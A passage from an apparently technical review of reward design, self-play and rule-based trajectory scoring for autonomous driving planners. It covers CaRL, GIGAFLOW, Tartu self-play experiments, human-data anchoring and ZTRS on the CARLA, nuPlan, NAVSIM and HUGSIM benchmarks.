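where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step. Each $p_t$ is a soft penalty factor, equal to 1 while the car respects a rule such as the speed limit and lower while it breaks it. $T$ is a terminal penalty, equal to 1 for a collision or for running a red light and 0 otherwise.

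A car that completes its route without breaking a rule earns 100 points. If it crashes halfway, it keeps the 50 it has earned, minus a 1-point penalty, and loses the chance to earn the other 50, so nearly all of the penalty for crashing comes from ending the episode. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, the car would lose 5 points by speeding through a tenth of the route. A factor can be zero only for rules that an untrained planner can follow. An untrained planner always drives jerkily, so a comfort factor of zero would leave it with no reward to learn from. The terminal penalty must also stay small, or an untrained planner would do better by not driving.

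Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for the design:

- The total reward is finite. A route holds only 100 points, so the car cannot collect more by repeating or prolonging something. Under an older reward, some planners learned to wait at green lights because stopping at the next red one paid so well.
- The reward specifies what the car should achieve, not how, so it contains no desired speed or position from a rule-based planner.
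- The behaviour that earns the most reward also earns the best benchmark score. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, which is close to the reward itself.

The older reward comes from Roach, a popular reinforcement learning planner for CARLA. This reward adds up terms for being near a desired speed, position and heading, which gives the planner detailed feedback at every step. CaRL's reward gives far less guidance. Jaeger and colleagues trained planners with both rewards at two mini-batch sizes, where a mini-batch is the set of driving steps used to compute the average gradient for one update. The table gives the average driving score out of 100 over five training runs, and the spread between runs.

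| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the small mini-batch, Roach's hints added 13 points. With the large one, the planner trained on them stood still on many routes, because a stationary car earns the position and heading rewards if it is in the right place and facing the right way. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes noise that would otherwise help training escape such a local optimum. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, and the two rewards' best results are within a few points of each other. The stronger argument for the simple reward is that it works with large mini-batches, which let many simulators collect data in parallel.

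CaRL used this to train on 300 million steps, about 30 times as many as earlier work, with a mini-batch of 16,384. Training took a week on one computer with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The planner's driving score was 64 on a test of 36 routes, each one to two kilometres long with between 5 and 21 staged hazards. A similar planner trained on 10 million steps scored 31.

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
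|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Handwritten rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

The rule-based planner still scores nine points higher than CaRL. It has an unfair advantage because it receives the type of each upcoming hazard from CARLA and has special rules for some of them, and such rules could hardly cover the variety of real roads. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4. CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach reflects differences in training data and settings as well as the reward. Roach trained on a thirtieth of the data and with its original settings, and better settings had already raised its score from 22 to 34 with the same reward. All planners could train in the six towns used for the test.

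On nuPlan, CaRL trained on 500 million steps. Simulations there last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and a crash after that would not have reduced its reward, so Jaeger and colleagues added a constant bonus for every moment without a crash. CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other cars replayed their recordings and 90.6 when they reacted. The best imitation planner in the comparison, Diffusion Planner, fell from 89.6 to 82.7 when the other cars reacted, which suggests that learning in a simulator that responds to the car makes a planner less dependent on recorded traffic. The rule-based PDM-Closed was again slightly better than CaRL, with 92.8 and 92.1.

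This benchmark is fairly easy, however. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a planner can get a near-perfect score by following the lane and checking for collisions. The reactive cars run the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from its desired speed and the gap to the car ahead. They keep to their lanes and rarely do anything surprising, so a planner can do well without learning to negotiate with them.

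### Self-play

In self-play, every car in the simulation runs the policy that is being trained. Each car sees the scene from its own position and receives its own reward. At first they all drive at random. As the policy improves, the surrounding traffic improves too, and the cars have to learn to merge, give way and take gaps among others that are learning the same things. Nobody has to write a model of how other drivers behave, and every car provides training data.

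Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of this kind of driving. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, produces 42 years of driving per hour on a computer with eight GPUs. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, training ran for ten days, or about 10,000 years of driving at that rate. The policy used no human driving data, yet it beat the previous best results on three benchmarks, including one with recorded human traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. The other vehicles in that test were copies of the same policy, so the result doesn't show how long it would drive without an incident among other kinds of drivers.

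If every car had the same reward, they would all learn to drive in the same way. GIGAFLOW avoids this by drawing the weights of the reward at random for each car. Car $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j c_i^{\,j} R^j$$

where $R^j$ are the individual terms, such as collisions or comfort, and $c_i^{\,j}$ are that car's own weights for the current episode. The network gets these weights as inputs, along with what the car observes. It therefore learns how to drive for any combination of weights, and the same network can control a reckless driver and a timid one on the same street. After training, an engineer picks one combination and keeps it fixed.

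Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed this recipe and listed their reward terms in full. The main ones are:

| Event | Reward | Range of the weight $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint on the route | $+0.25$ | fixed |
| Hitting another vehicle at $v$ m/s | $-C(1+0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road border at $v$ m/s | $-C(1+0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
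| Crossing the line at a red light | $-C$ | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating or braking above 3 m/s², per step | $-C$ | 0 to 0.01 |

Other small terms reward driving along the road and close to the lane centre. The preferred lane position is also random, and for some cars it is up to 30 centimetres to one side of the centre. A car with a collision weight of 0.9 that hits another at 10 m/s loses 1.8 points, as much as it earns from seven waypoints. A car with a weight of 0.05 loses 0.1 points, less than half of what it earns from one waypoint. A collision ends the drive only for cars with a weight of at least 0.5, so cars with lower weights keep driving and earning points.

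To check whether the random weights affected the cars' behavior, Sisask and colleagues recorded what the cars did late in training. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. The weight for leaving the road made a difference only up to about 0.25, above which all cars avoided the border equally.

Distelzweig and colleagues used the same method to train a single network to drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. The aggressive style led to the most collisions. The cautious style was unexpectedly uncomfortable, because its low speed limit and the wide gap it had to keep made the car continually adjust its speed.

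### Traffic rules that self-play does not teach

Sisask and colleagues want to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained their policy on a map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode put 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a square 200 metres across, along with parked cars and pedestrians who walked along fixed paths. They varied each vehicle's grip, steering and acceleration without giving the network this information. Without the variation in steering and acceleration, the policy made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls.

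The August 2026 results are far below GIGAFLOW's. On CARLA's standard test routes, the better-driving of two networks completed 84% of the distance but had a driving score of 29, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. Most of the lost points came from running red lights and stop signs, not from collisions. Across three sets of routes, the network hit other vehicles 15 times and a pedestrian once, which is similar to GIGAFLOW.

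The training reward had no term for stop signs. Tartu's map stores them together with yield signs, which are much more common, and a car shouldn't stop at a yield sign when nobody is coming. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% there was nobody to give way to, in 24% the car yielded but stopped before or after the sign, and in the remaining 14% it created a dangerous situation.

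Of 110 red-light violations reviewed, about 84% came from a difference in definitions. CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red, whereas the training reward penalises only crossing the line while the light is red. In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the line, which the training reward did not penalise.

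Other tests on the Tartu map show that the cars learned to change lanes before a turn without a reward for it, but did not learn who has priority at an intersection. In 128 scenes where the car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it changed lanes in time in all but one. In 63 scenes, two cars approached an intersection, one of them on a side road with a yield line. They never collided, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of cases. When Sisask and colleagues hid the yield line from the network, the outcome changed in only one scene.

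The car stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71%, and passed in front of them in 15%.

The policy also failed in CARLA in a situation like that of the parked van. When it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, both braked in time, but neither then made way, so both stayed stuck. CARLA's scripted cars do not make way in this situation, whereas in self-play the oncoming car would have been a copy of the policy and might have done so.

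This is not a clean test of GIGAFLOW's method, because the networks had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of GIGAFLOW's, and trained on one GPU and on a different map. The one that drove better had 57 years of experience. Sisask and colleagues cannot explain why GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights with what they believe was a very similar reward. Better reward terms, such as a penalty for driving through an intersection on red whichever lane the car uses, could add some of the missing behaviour. Yielding is harder to add because the researchers have not found a general formula for whether a car has yielded.

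### Unfamiliar traffic

The stand-off in CARLA suggests that a policy trained with copies of itself can adapt too closely to their behavior. In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues tested this with BehaviorBench, which contains 1,000 crowded scenes and 1,000 randomly chosen scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The planner under test drives one car, and the surrounding cars can use IDM, a self-play policy, or a model that imitates human drivers, or they can replay the original recording.

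They trained self-play planners for up to 100 billion steps, which is about 320 years of driving at ten steps per second. They used two rewards, a simple one that covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and a richer one that added terms for comfort and lane keeping. The planner trained on the simple reward caused almost no collisions when the other cars also used the simple-reward policy. When the other cars used IDM, its collision rate was about ten times higher and did not improve steadily with more training. The planner trained on the richer reward showed the same pattern with a larger gap. More training in one kind of traffic therefore did not prepare the planner for another kind, even one as predictable as IDM.

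The planner was still better than the alternatives in crowded scenes. BehaviorBench gives zero for causing a collision, leaving the road or not reaching the goal, and otherwise up to 100 for comfort and lane keeping. The simple-reward planner, trained by self-play, scored 59 among self-play cars, 45 among IDM cars and 37 among replayed ones. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 29, 24 and 21, since it cannot change lanes and often gets stuck. On nuPlan's easier benchmark, PDM-Closed scored 92 and the simple-reward planner scored 67. The simple-reward planner lost many of its points on comfort, where it scored 39 out of 100, and its reward did not include comfort.

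A combination of PDM-Closed and the self-play policy did best. It uses PDM-Closed as long as that planner can find an acceptable trajectory. Otherwise, it simulates each of the self-play policy's most likely actions for a second and picks the best. This scored 57 among IDM cars in the crowded scenes and 92 on nuPlan.

The self-play planners in the experiment all had fixed reward weights, so each one had trained among drivers with a single style. Distelzweig and colleagues regard GIGAFLOW's random weights as an effective solution, but one that takes a lot of computing time. Somebody also has to choose the ranges from which the weights are drawn. No planner trained at GIGAFLOW's scale has yet been tested on BehaviorBench.

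### Self-play from camera images

The self-play policies above receive the exact positions of lanes and vehicles as lists of numbers, but an end-to-end planner works only from sensor data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that draws each car's camera view, with vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips. The images are so simple that one GPU can produce 50,000 per second.

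Reinforcement learning with a large image network was still too slow, so they split the training into three stages:

1. A small teacher network, which sees exact positions, learns by self-play with random reward weights, as in GIGAFLOW. It trains for 25 billion steps.
2. A student network, which sees only the pictures, drives all the cars. At each point, a copy of the simulation shows where the teacher would have gone from there, and the student learns to output that trajectory. This takes 150 million steps.
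3. The student learns to use real camera images. Rowe and colleagues paired real photographs with drawings of the same scene and trained only the part of the network that processes images, until it produced the same internal signals for both.

The student has a target trajectory for every scene, but that target comes from the teacher, which learned from rewards, so no human trajectory is used as a target at any stage. In a comparison using a smaller network, reinforcement learning from images took about 3,000 times as many steps as learning from the teacher to reach the same performance.

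Rowe and colleagues compared each student with the same network trained to imitate human drivers. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop test built from reconstructions of real streets, a student that outputs a single trajectory scored 33.2, against 20.7 for imitation. The gap was smaller for a student that proposes 64 trajectories and picks one, which scored 38.5 against 35.7. On a hard set of NAVSIM scenes, the single-trajectory student scored 29.5 against 25.5, and the 64-trajectory student scored 50.1 against 48.3, but imitation with additional simulated recovery data reached 54.7.

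The imitation-trained network with 64 proposals outscored the self-play student by 32.5 to 21.6 on HUGSIM's most extreme level, where other cars try to cause a crash. Rowe and colleagues found that it tends to drive fast and so escapes the attackers, while the student gives way to them and gets stuck. In collisions, the imitation-trained network was moving at 5.3 m/s on average and the student at 2.0 m/s.

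Much of the benefit comes from letting the student drive during training. The single-trajectory network scored 18.6 on HUGSIM when it only imitated the teacher's drives. Letting the student control one car raised the score to 30.1, and letting it control all of them raised it to 33.2. But the boxes and strips leave out debris, weather and unusual obstacles, so the student has never had to plan around them.

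### Conventions that humans do not share

Two cars that meet at a parked van need a convention about who goes first. In many countries, the car whose side is blocked has to wait. The opposite rule would work just as well if everybody followed it, and a reward for arriving safely is equally high under both, so self-play can produce either. A policy that learned the wrong convention would drive safely among copies of itself but would fail to yield to human drivers who expected it to wait, and could hit them.

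In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) object to pure self-play mainly because a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The Tartu cars that gave way when they had priority are a mild real example. Designers can add reward terms until the behaviour looks right, but this is slow, and GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned terms. Cornelisse and colleagues propose using a small amount of human driving data instead.

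They first train an anchor, a network that imitates a short set of recordings. It is a poor driver. With 30 minutes of data, it reached its goal without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes with replayed human traffic. They then train the real policy by self-play, with a reward of $+1$ for reaching the goal and $-1$ for a collision or leaving the road, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_o\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

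where $\tau$ is the anchor, $o$ is what the car observes, and $\lambda$ is 0.075. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's. Suppose the anchor would brake with a probability of 0.9 and hold its speed with a probability of 0.1. If the policy's probabilities are equal, the divergence is 0.37. If the policy would brake with a probability of only 0.1, it is 1.76. The policy can still depart from the anchor where the reward makes it worthwhile, which is how it becomes a much better driver than the network it stays close to.

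The main test used 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the planner's fault if the planner was driving towards a vehicle in front of it.

| Planner | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached goal cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
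| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| SMART, imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the cars left the road more than twice as often, so the share of clean drives hardly changed. The size of the reduction in collisions is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Cornelisse and colleagues put the at-fault rate of pure self-play with the most training maps at 0.5 to 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.1% rate for pure self-play in this comparison.

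Policies also improve when they train on more maps, so a fairer comparison holds the number of maps constant. Cornelisse and colleagues made this comparison on the 200 scenes in which the most paths cross. The table gives the share of drives with an at-fault collision.

| Maps used in self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
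| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The anchor helped at every map count, but adding maps helped far more. Increasing the number of maps from 10 to 10,000 cut collisions by more than 90%, with or without human driving data. Three hours of that data did no better than 30 minutes, so the amount seems unimportant within this range. The maps also carry some human influence, because each comes with starting positions and goals from a real recording.

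When the other cars in these 200 scenes ran IDM instead of replaying recordings, the anchor still helped about as much with up to 1,000 maps. With 100 maps, for example, 30 minutes of human driving reduced the at-fault rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. With more maps, the benefit shrank or disappeared. At 10,000 maps, the rate was 3.2% without human driving, 3.5% with 30 minutes and 3.0% with three hours. At 50,000 maps, the corresponding rates were 3.8%, 2.8% and 3.6%. The anchor therefore seems to improve driving in general when maps are scarce, and to help mainly with human traffic when maps are plentiful.

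The anchor also slowed the cars down. Pure self-play finished its drives in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds, while the anchored policy took 64. The reward had no term for speed, but the discount factor was 0.99, so a goal reached after 38 steps was worth $0.99^{38} = 0.68$ at the start and one reached after 64 steps only 0.53. Human drivers don't have this incentive to hurry. Jaeger and colleagues also rely on discounting to encourage faster driving in CaRL, whose reward has no term for arriving sooner.

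In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) had already anchored self-play to human driving, using a much stronger anchor. Their anchor was an existing traffic model, trained on Waymo's full dataset, that takes the whole scene as input and gives a probability for every car's next movement. They scored realism from 0 to 1 by comparing speeds, distances and road positions with the recordings. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, the anchored policy 0.741 and the anchor 0.766. The policy was about 50 times smaller than the anchor and ran about ten times faster, which is useful for simulating traffic.

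Chang and colleagues tried two ways of using the anchor. Rewarding the car for actions that were likely under the anchor did not make its driving more realistic, probably because there are often several normal things to do and this reward favours only the most common one. Penalising the KL divergence did make the driving more realistic, and with that penalty in place they could remove the reward for reaching the goal without losing realism. The remaining objective is mostly to resemble human drivers, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road, so it is closer to imitation than to a designed reward.

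A weak anchor worked nearly as well. When Cornelisse and colleagues replaced theirs with a small model whose own realism was 0.64, the policy still reached 0.73. They also found that realism stopped improving after 30 minutes of human driving. Realism is not the same as good driving, though. Chang and colleagues describe a car that did nothing wrong but lost points because it went straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

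In the replay tests, the human drivers are recordings, so they cannot respond to the planner. Such a test can show that a car waits at the van when the recorded driver came through first, but not what that driver would have done if the car had started to pull out.

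## Scoring a fixed list of trajectories by rules

Reinforcement learning in simulation has to try actions to find out how good they are. But if a planner can only choose from a fixed list of trajectories, a program can score the whole list in advance. In October 2025, Li and colleagues at NVIDIA and Fudan University used this approach to train ZTRS, a planner that uses camera images to choose from a list of 16,384 four-second trajectories.

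The scores come from the EPDMS rules. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the NAVSIM simulator applies them. A controller first steers a bicycle model of the car along the trajectory, giving the car's state every tenth of a second. The car fails the drivable-area check if any corner is off the road at any of these moments. It fails the time-to-collision check if keeping its speed and heading for another second would cause an at-fault collision.

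The training set has about 103,000 scenes, so the full table contains about 1.7 billion trajectory scores. The program has to compute them only once, because neither the scenes nor the list changes during training. Li, Liu and colleagues report that scoring a list half as long takes about a day on 32 machines.

ZTRS takes as input the list of trajectories and an image stitched together from three forward-facing cameras. For each trajectory, it outputs a probability and predicts the score each rule would give. It then picks the trajectory with the best weighted average of the probability and the predicted scores. Because it predicts these scores from the image, it needs no simulator on the road.

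### From sampling to a sum over the list

For a single decision in a scene $s$, the policy gradient is

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\Psi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $\Psi(s,a)$ is the advantage of trajectory $a$. The expectation is an average in which each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability. Writing it out, and using the fact that the gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, gives

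$$g = \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\Psi(s,a)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = \sum_{a} \Psi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The probabilities cancel, leaving a plain sum over the list. Li and colleagues call training with this sum exhaustive policy optimisation (EPO). Ordinary reinforcement learning can rarely use EPO, because the simulator would have to play out every possible action from every state. ZTRS can use it because it makes only one decision per scene and looks up the scores in the table.

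Suppose the list for the street with the parked van has only three trajectories. The network gives each one a number $z_i$, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The sum above then tells the computer to change each number in proportion to

$$p_i\,\big(\Psi_i - \bar{\Psi}\big)$$

where $\bar{\Psi}$ is the average score, weighted by the current probabilities. If all three trajectories start out equally likely, the average of the made-up scores below is 0.5. A step size of 3 gives these changes:

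| Trajectory | Score | Probability before | Change in $z$ | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0.6 | 0.333 | +0.1 | 0.345 |
| Pass with plenty of room | 0.9 | 0.333 | +0.4 | 0.466 |
| Pass over the pavement | 0 | 0.333 | −0.5 | 0.189 |

The expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.63 in one update. With sampling, the planner might have drawn "wait" and received only its score of 0.6. The basic policy gradient would then have made waiting more likely and the other two trajectories, including the best one, less likely. Over many draws, the sampled updates average to the changes in the table, but any single update can change the probabilities in the wrong direction.

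### Avoiding the cold start

A policy that starts from random choices seldom finds a good trajectory, so it has little to learn from. Many planners avoid this cold-start problem by learning from human driving first. If 100 of the 16,384 trajectories are good in a difficult scene, a random sample of 16 has only about a 9% chance of containing at least one of them, but EPO's sum includes all 100 in every update. Li, Liu and colleagues found that good trajectories are indeed scarce, with the scores in their list heavily skewed towards zero.

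Li and colleagues compared EPO with two methods that sample trajectories from the same list: REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several samples from the same scene. EPO did better early in training and fluctuated less. With two random seeds, it reached 85.3 and 85.5 EPDMS on Navtest, NAVSIM's standard test set, while REINFORCE reached 75.0 and 72.6.

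REINFORCE still learned a good deal, which suggests that the list itself solves part of the problem, because even a random choice from it is a motion a car could plausibly make. EPO also doesn't help with a good trajectory whose probability has already fallen close to zero, because the factor $p_i$ in the update is then tiny and the trajectory's high score has little effect.

### Results on hard scenes and in closed loop

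Navhard is a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes with a two-stage test. The first stage scores the plan in 244 recorded scenes. The second uses 4,164 artificial follow-up scenes, which show what the cameras would see from other positions. *SimWAM* (2026) notes that other road users react to the car in the second stage. *Adaptive-WAM* (2026) reports that the follow-up scenes that start closest to where the first plan ended count most.

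The closest comparison is with GTRS-Dense, a planner from *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) that also scores a fixed list but learns partly from human trajectories. DriveSuprim is another such planner. All three use the same image-processing network, V2-99, in the results below. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, receives the true positions of everything around it.

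| Planner | Human trajectories in training | Progress, stage 1 | Progress, stage 2 | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTRS | no | 66.7 | 63.6 | 45.5 |
| DriveSuprim | yes | 76.1 | 80.3 | 42.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | yes | 72.8 | 69.5 | 41.7 |
| PDM-Closed | no network | 100 | 100 | 51.3 |

ZTRS beat GTRS-Dense by 3.8 points. The two were almost equal at avoiding collisions, but ZTRS left the road slightly less often. In the second stage, it also kept to its lane better and its successive plans were more consistent.

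The 45.5 also depends on how many trajectories ZTRS chooses from at test time. ZTRS trained on all 16,384 trajectories but chose from only 8,192 on Navhard. With the full list, it scored 43.4. On Navtest the full list did better, with 85.3 against 82.0, so no single setting was best on both. GTRS-Dense also trains on a longer list than it chooses from, so the comparison on Navhard is reasonably fair.

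Later papers give ZTRS a higher Navhard score. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists ZTRS at 48.1, with the same component scores, and PDM-Closed at 56.6. The difference probably comes from a correction to the benchmark's software, since *Vault* (2026) warns that the original and corrected versions filter human violations differently and that scores from the two are not comparable.

In the later listings, newer planners trained without human trajectories score higher than ZTRS. A planner by He and colleagues scored 57.1 in September 2026, and *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 59.4 in October. Both trained a camera-based student to copy a teacher that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning in simulation. Both still use rule-based scoring, but to rank trajectories that a network proposes for the scene instead of a fixed list.

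Li and colleagues also tested ZTRS on HUGSIM, the closed-loop test built from reconstructed streets, without training it there. HUGSIM's HD-Score combines the share of the route completed with checks for collisions, leaving the road, time-to-collision and comfort. ZTRS has an HD-Score of 28.9 and a route completion of 42.6% in the paper's text, but 32.9 and 42.0% in its table. GTRS-Dense has 28.2 and 34.5% in the table.

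ZTRS's scores on HUGSIM's four difficulty levels support the table's figure. They average 31.0 when weighted by number of scenes and 33.9 when weighted equally, and 28.9 is outside that range. The table also lists 28.9 as the score of another planner, UniAD, so it may be a copying error. ZTRS leads GTRS-Dense by 4.7 points with the table's figure but by only 0.7 with 28.9.

UniAD, which learns from human driving, beat ZTRS on the two hardest levels, 27.3 to 21.1 and 14.3 to 9.8. UniAD's training data partly overlapped with the test scenes, which gave it an advantage. The hardest level is also a poor measure of driving. Xiong and colleagues found in a later release of HUGSIM that other vehicles sometimes hit the car whatever it does, and that a policy that only accelerates straight ahead outscored every planner that reacts to traffic.

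In a HUGSIM scene resembling the street with the van, ZTRS safely completes a route that takes it past a parked car while another vehicle approaches. Li and colleagues take the closed-loop results as evidence that ZTRS has not merely learned to exploit its training score. The evidence is limited because the HD-Score shares several rules with the training score.

### What each part of the objective does

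Li and colleagues trained ZTRS with only some of the rules in the reward and tested it on Navtest to see what the different rules contribute. The safety group contains the four gates, time-to-collision and lane keeping. All figures are out of 100.

| Rules in the reward | No at-fault collision | Progress | Comfort | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
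| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 96.0 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 98.2 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

With safety rules alone, the planner drove uncomfortably and, as expected without a reward for progress, slowly. Adding a progress term removed most of the ordinary discomfort, even though the reward still had no comfort term. The collision score fell slightly with each addition, so including the other goals made the planner slightly less safe.

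Comfort terms raised the total by 2.9 points, nearly all of it through extended comfort, which measures whether successive plans agree. Extended comfort rose by 27.4 points and has a weight of 2 out of 16, so it adds about 3.4 points by itself. The test score includes all the rules, so a planner trained on only some of them was bound to be at a disadvantage.

A second experiment compared different training targets for the same network:

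| Training target | Progress | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human trajectory | 88.5 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| The single best-scoring trajectory | 88.3 | 18.5 | 76.7 |
| All scores | 89.3 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| All scores, with a penalty for inconsistent plans | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

Training the planner to copy the best-scoring trajectory worked badly because many trajectories in a scene have nearly the same high score. A tiny difference decides which one ranks first, so the target can jump to a quite different trajectory from one moment to the next, and the car's plans jump with it. Training on all the scores avoids choosing a single target, but the planner still switched between good trajectories too often.

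The 0.2-point penalty for inconsistent plans raised extended comfort from 53.8 to 77.2 but lowered progress from 89.3 to 84.1. Even with the penalty, the label-free planner scored 0.9 points below the same network trained on human trajectories. It had an advantage on the hard scenes but not in ordinary traffic.

### Slow driving, a fixed list and recorded traffic

ZTRS makes less progress than the imitation-trained planners on Navhard. Li and colleagues explain a similar gap on Navtest by saying that the progress term measures distance from the expert's trajectory, which ZTRS was not trained on. But their appendix defines the term as progress along the route of PDM-Closed, and ZTRS was trained on that term.

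The gates and the consistency penalty are more likely causes. A plan that makes two thirds of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores 0.896. If a faster plan would score 1 but might fail a gate and score 0, the slower plan has the higher expected score when the chance of failure exceeds 10.4%. In a difficult scene, a network that receives only camera images may often be that uncertain.

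The planner also can't output a trajectory that isn't on the list. Because the list comes from recorded human driving, an unusual evasive manoeuvre may have no close match. A longer list helps but takes more computation. *SparseDriveV2* combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles to get 262,144 trajectories, then narrows them to 400 before scoring those in detail.

Another solution is to search for good trajectories in each scene. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) bend the recorded human trajectory in many ways, score the results by rules, and train a planner on the best ones. This gives the planner several good trajectories per scene instead of one, but the search starts from a label, the recorded trajectory. EPO sums over every trajectory in the list, so it would need changes to work without one. Li and colleagues suggest giving each new trajectory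 the score of its nearest neighbour in the table.

In the training scenes, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If a plan pulls out in front of a car that would have slowed down to let it in, the simulator still records a collision. Xiong and colleagues object to this kind of training because the planner never learns how others would have responded. ZTRS also never plans again from the position its own plan led to, so it isn't trained to recover from its mistakes.

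On Navhard, ZTRS occasionally takes a path that doesn't match its navigation instruction, such as which way to turn. Li and colleagues consider this a common problem for planners that score a list of trajectories, and suggest tying the reward more closely to the instructions.

### When the rules are wrong

ZTRS drives from images alone, but the rules that train it need annotated scenes, and mistakes in the annotations become mistakes in the scores.

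Li, Liu and colleagues give an example from NAVSIM, whose map describes the road as adjoining polygons, some with small gaps between them. A car that drives over a gap may count as having left the road, which adds noise to the training data. For ZTRS, such an error would set the whole score to zero, because staying on the road is a gate. In the example with three trajectories, the update would then lower the probability of passing the van with plenty of room. Random errors partly cancel out over many scenes, but a gap in the map can affect every scene recorded at that spot.

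The original comfort check rates almost every trajectory as comfortable, so a planner learns very little from it. Li, Liu and colleagues used the newer version, which also includes the car's motion before the plan began and can therefore detect a sudden change at the start.

The planner FlowR2A learns to generate trajectories that match a requested score, whereas planners usually learn to predict the score of a given trajectory. A user can therefore request a trajectory with a perfect score. FlowR2A trains on 8,192 scored trajectories per scene, although it also has a component that imitates human drivers. The table shows its results on Navtest when it generates one trajectory per scene.

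| Requested score | Actual PDMS | Progress | TTC | No at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 96.4 | 98.9 |
| 0.95 | 90.3 | 85.1 | 95.6 | 98.6 |
| 1.00 | 89.6 | 88.4 | 92.6 | 98.0 |

Requesting a perfect score gave a worse result than requesting 0.95. The highest-scoring trajectories tend to go as far as possible without breaking a rule, so a small error is enough to make them break one. Li, Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the network data on when, and not only whether, a trajectory came too close to a collision or left the road during the four seconds. This raised the time-to-collision score from 88.8 to 94.9.

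Attempts to correct for bad rules can introduce new errors. The EPDMS filter, for example, ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this filter's effect on the scores used to train GTRS-Dense. Whenever the human driver failed a rule, the filter marked all 16,384 trajectories as passing it. This erased differences between good and bad trajectories in 10.9% of the training scenes, mostly for lane keeping. In a typical affected scene, more than 14,000 trajectories had failed the lane-keeping rule before the filter changed their scores.

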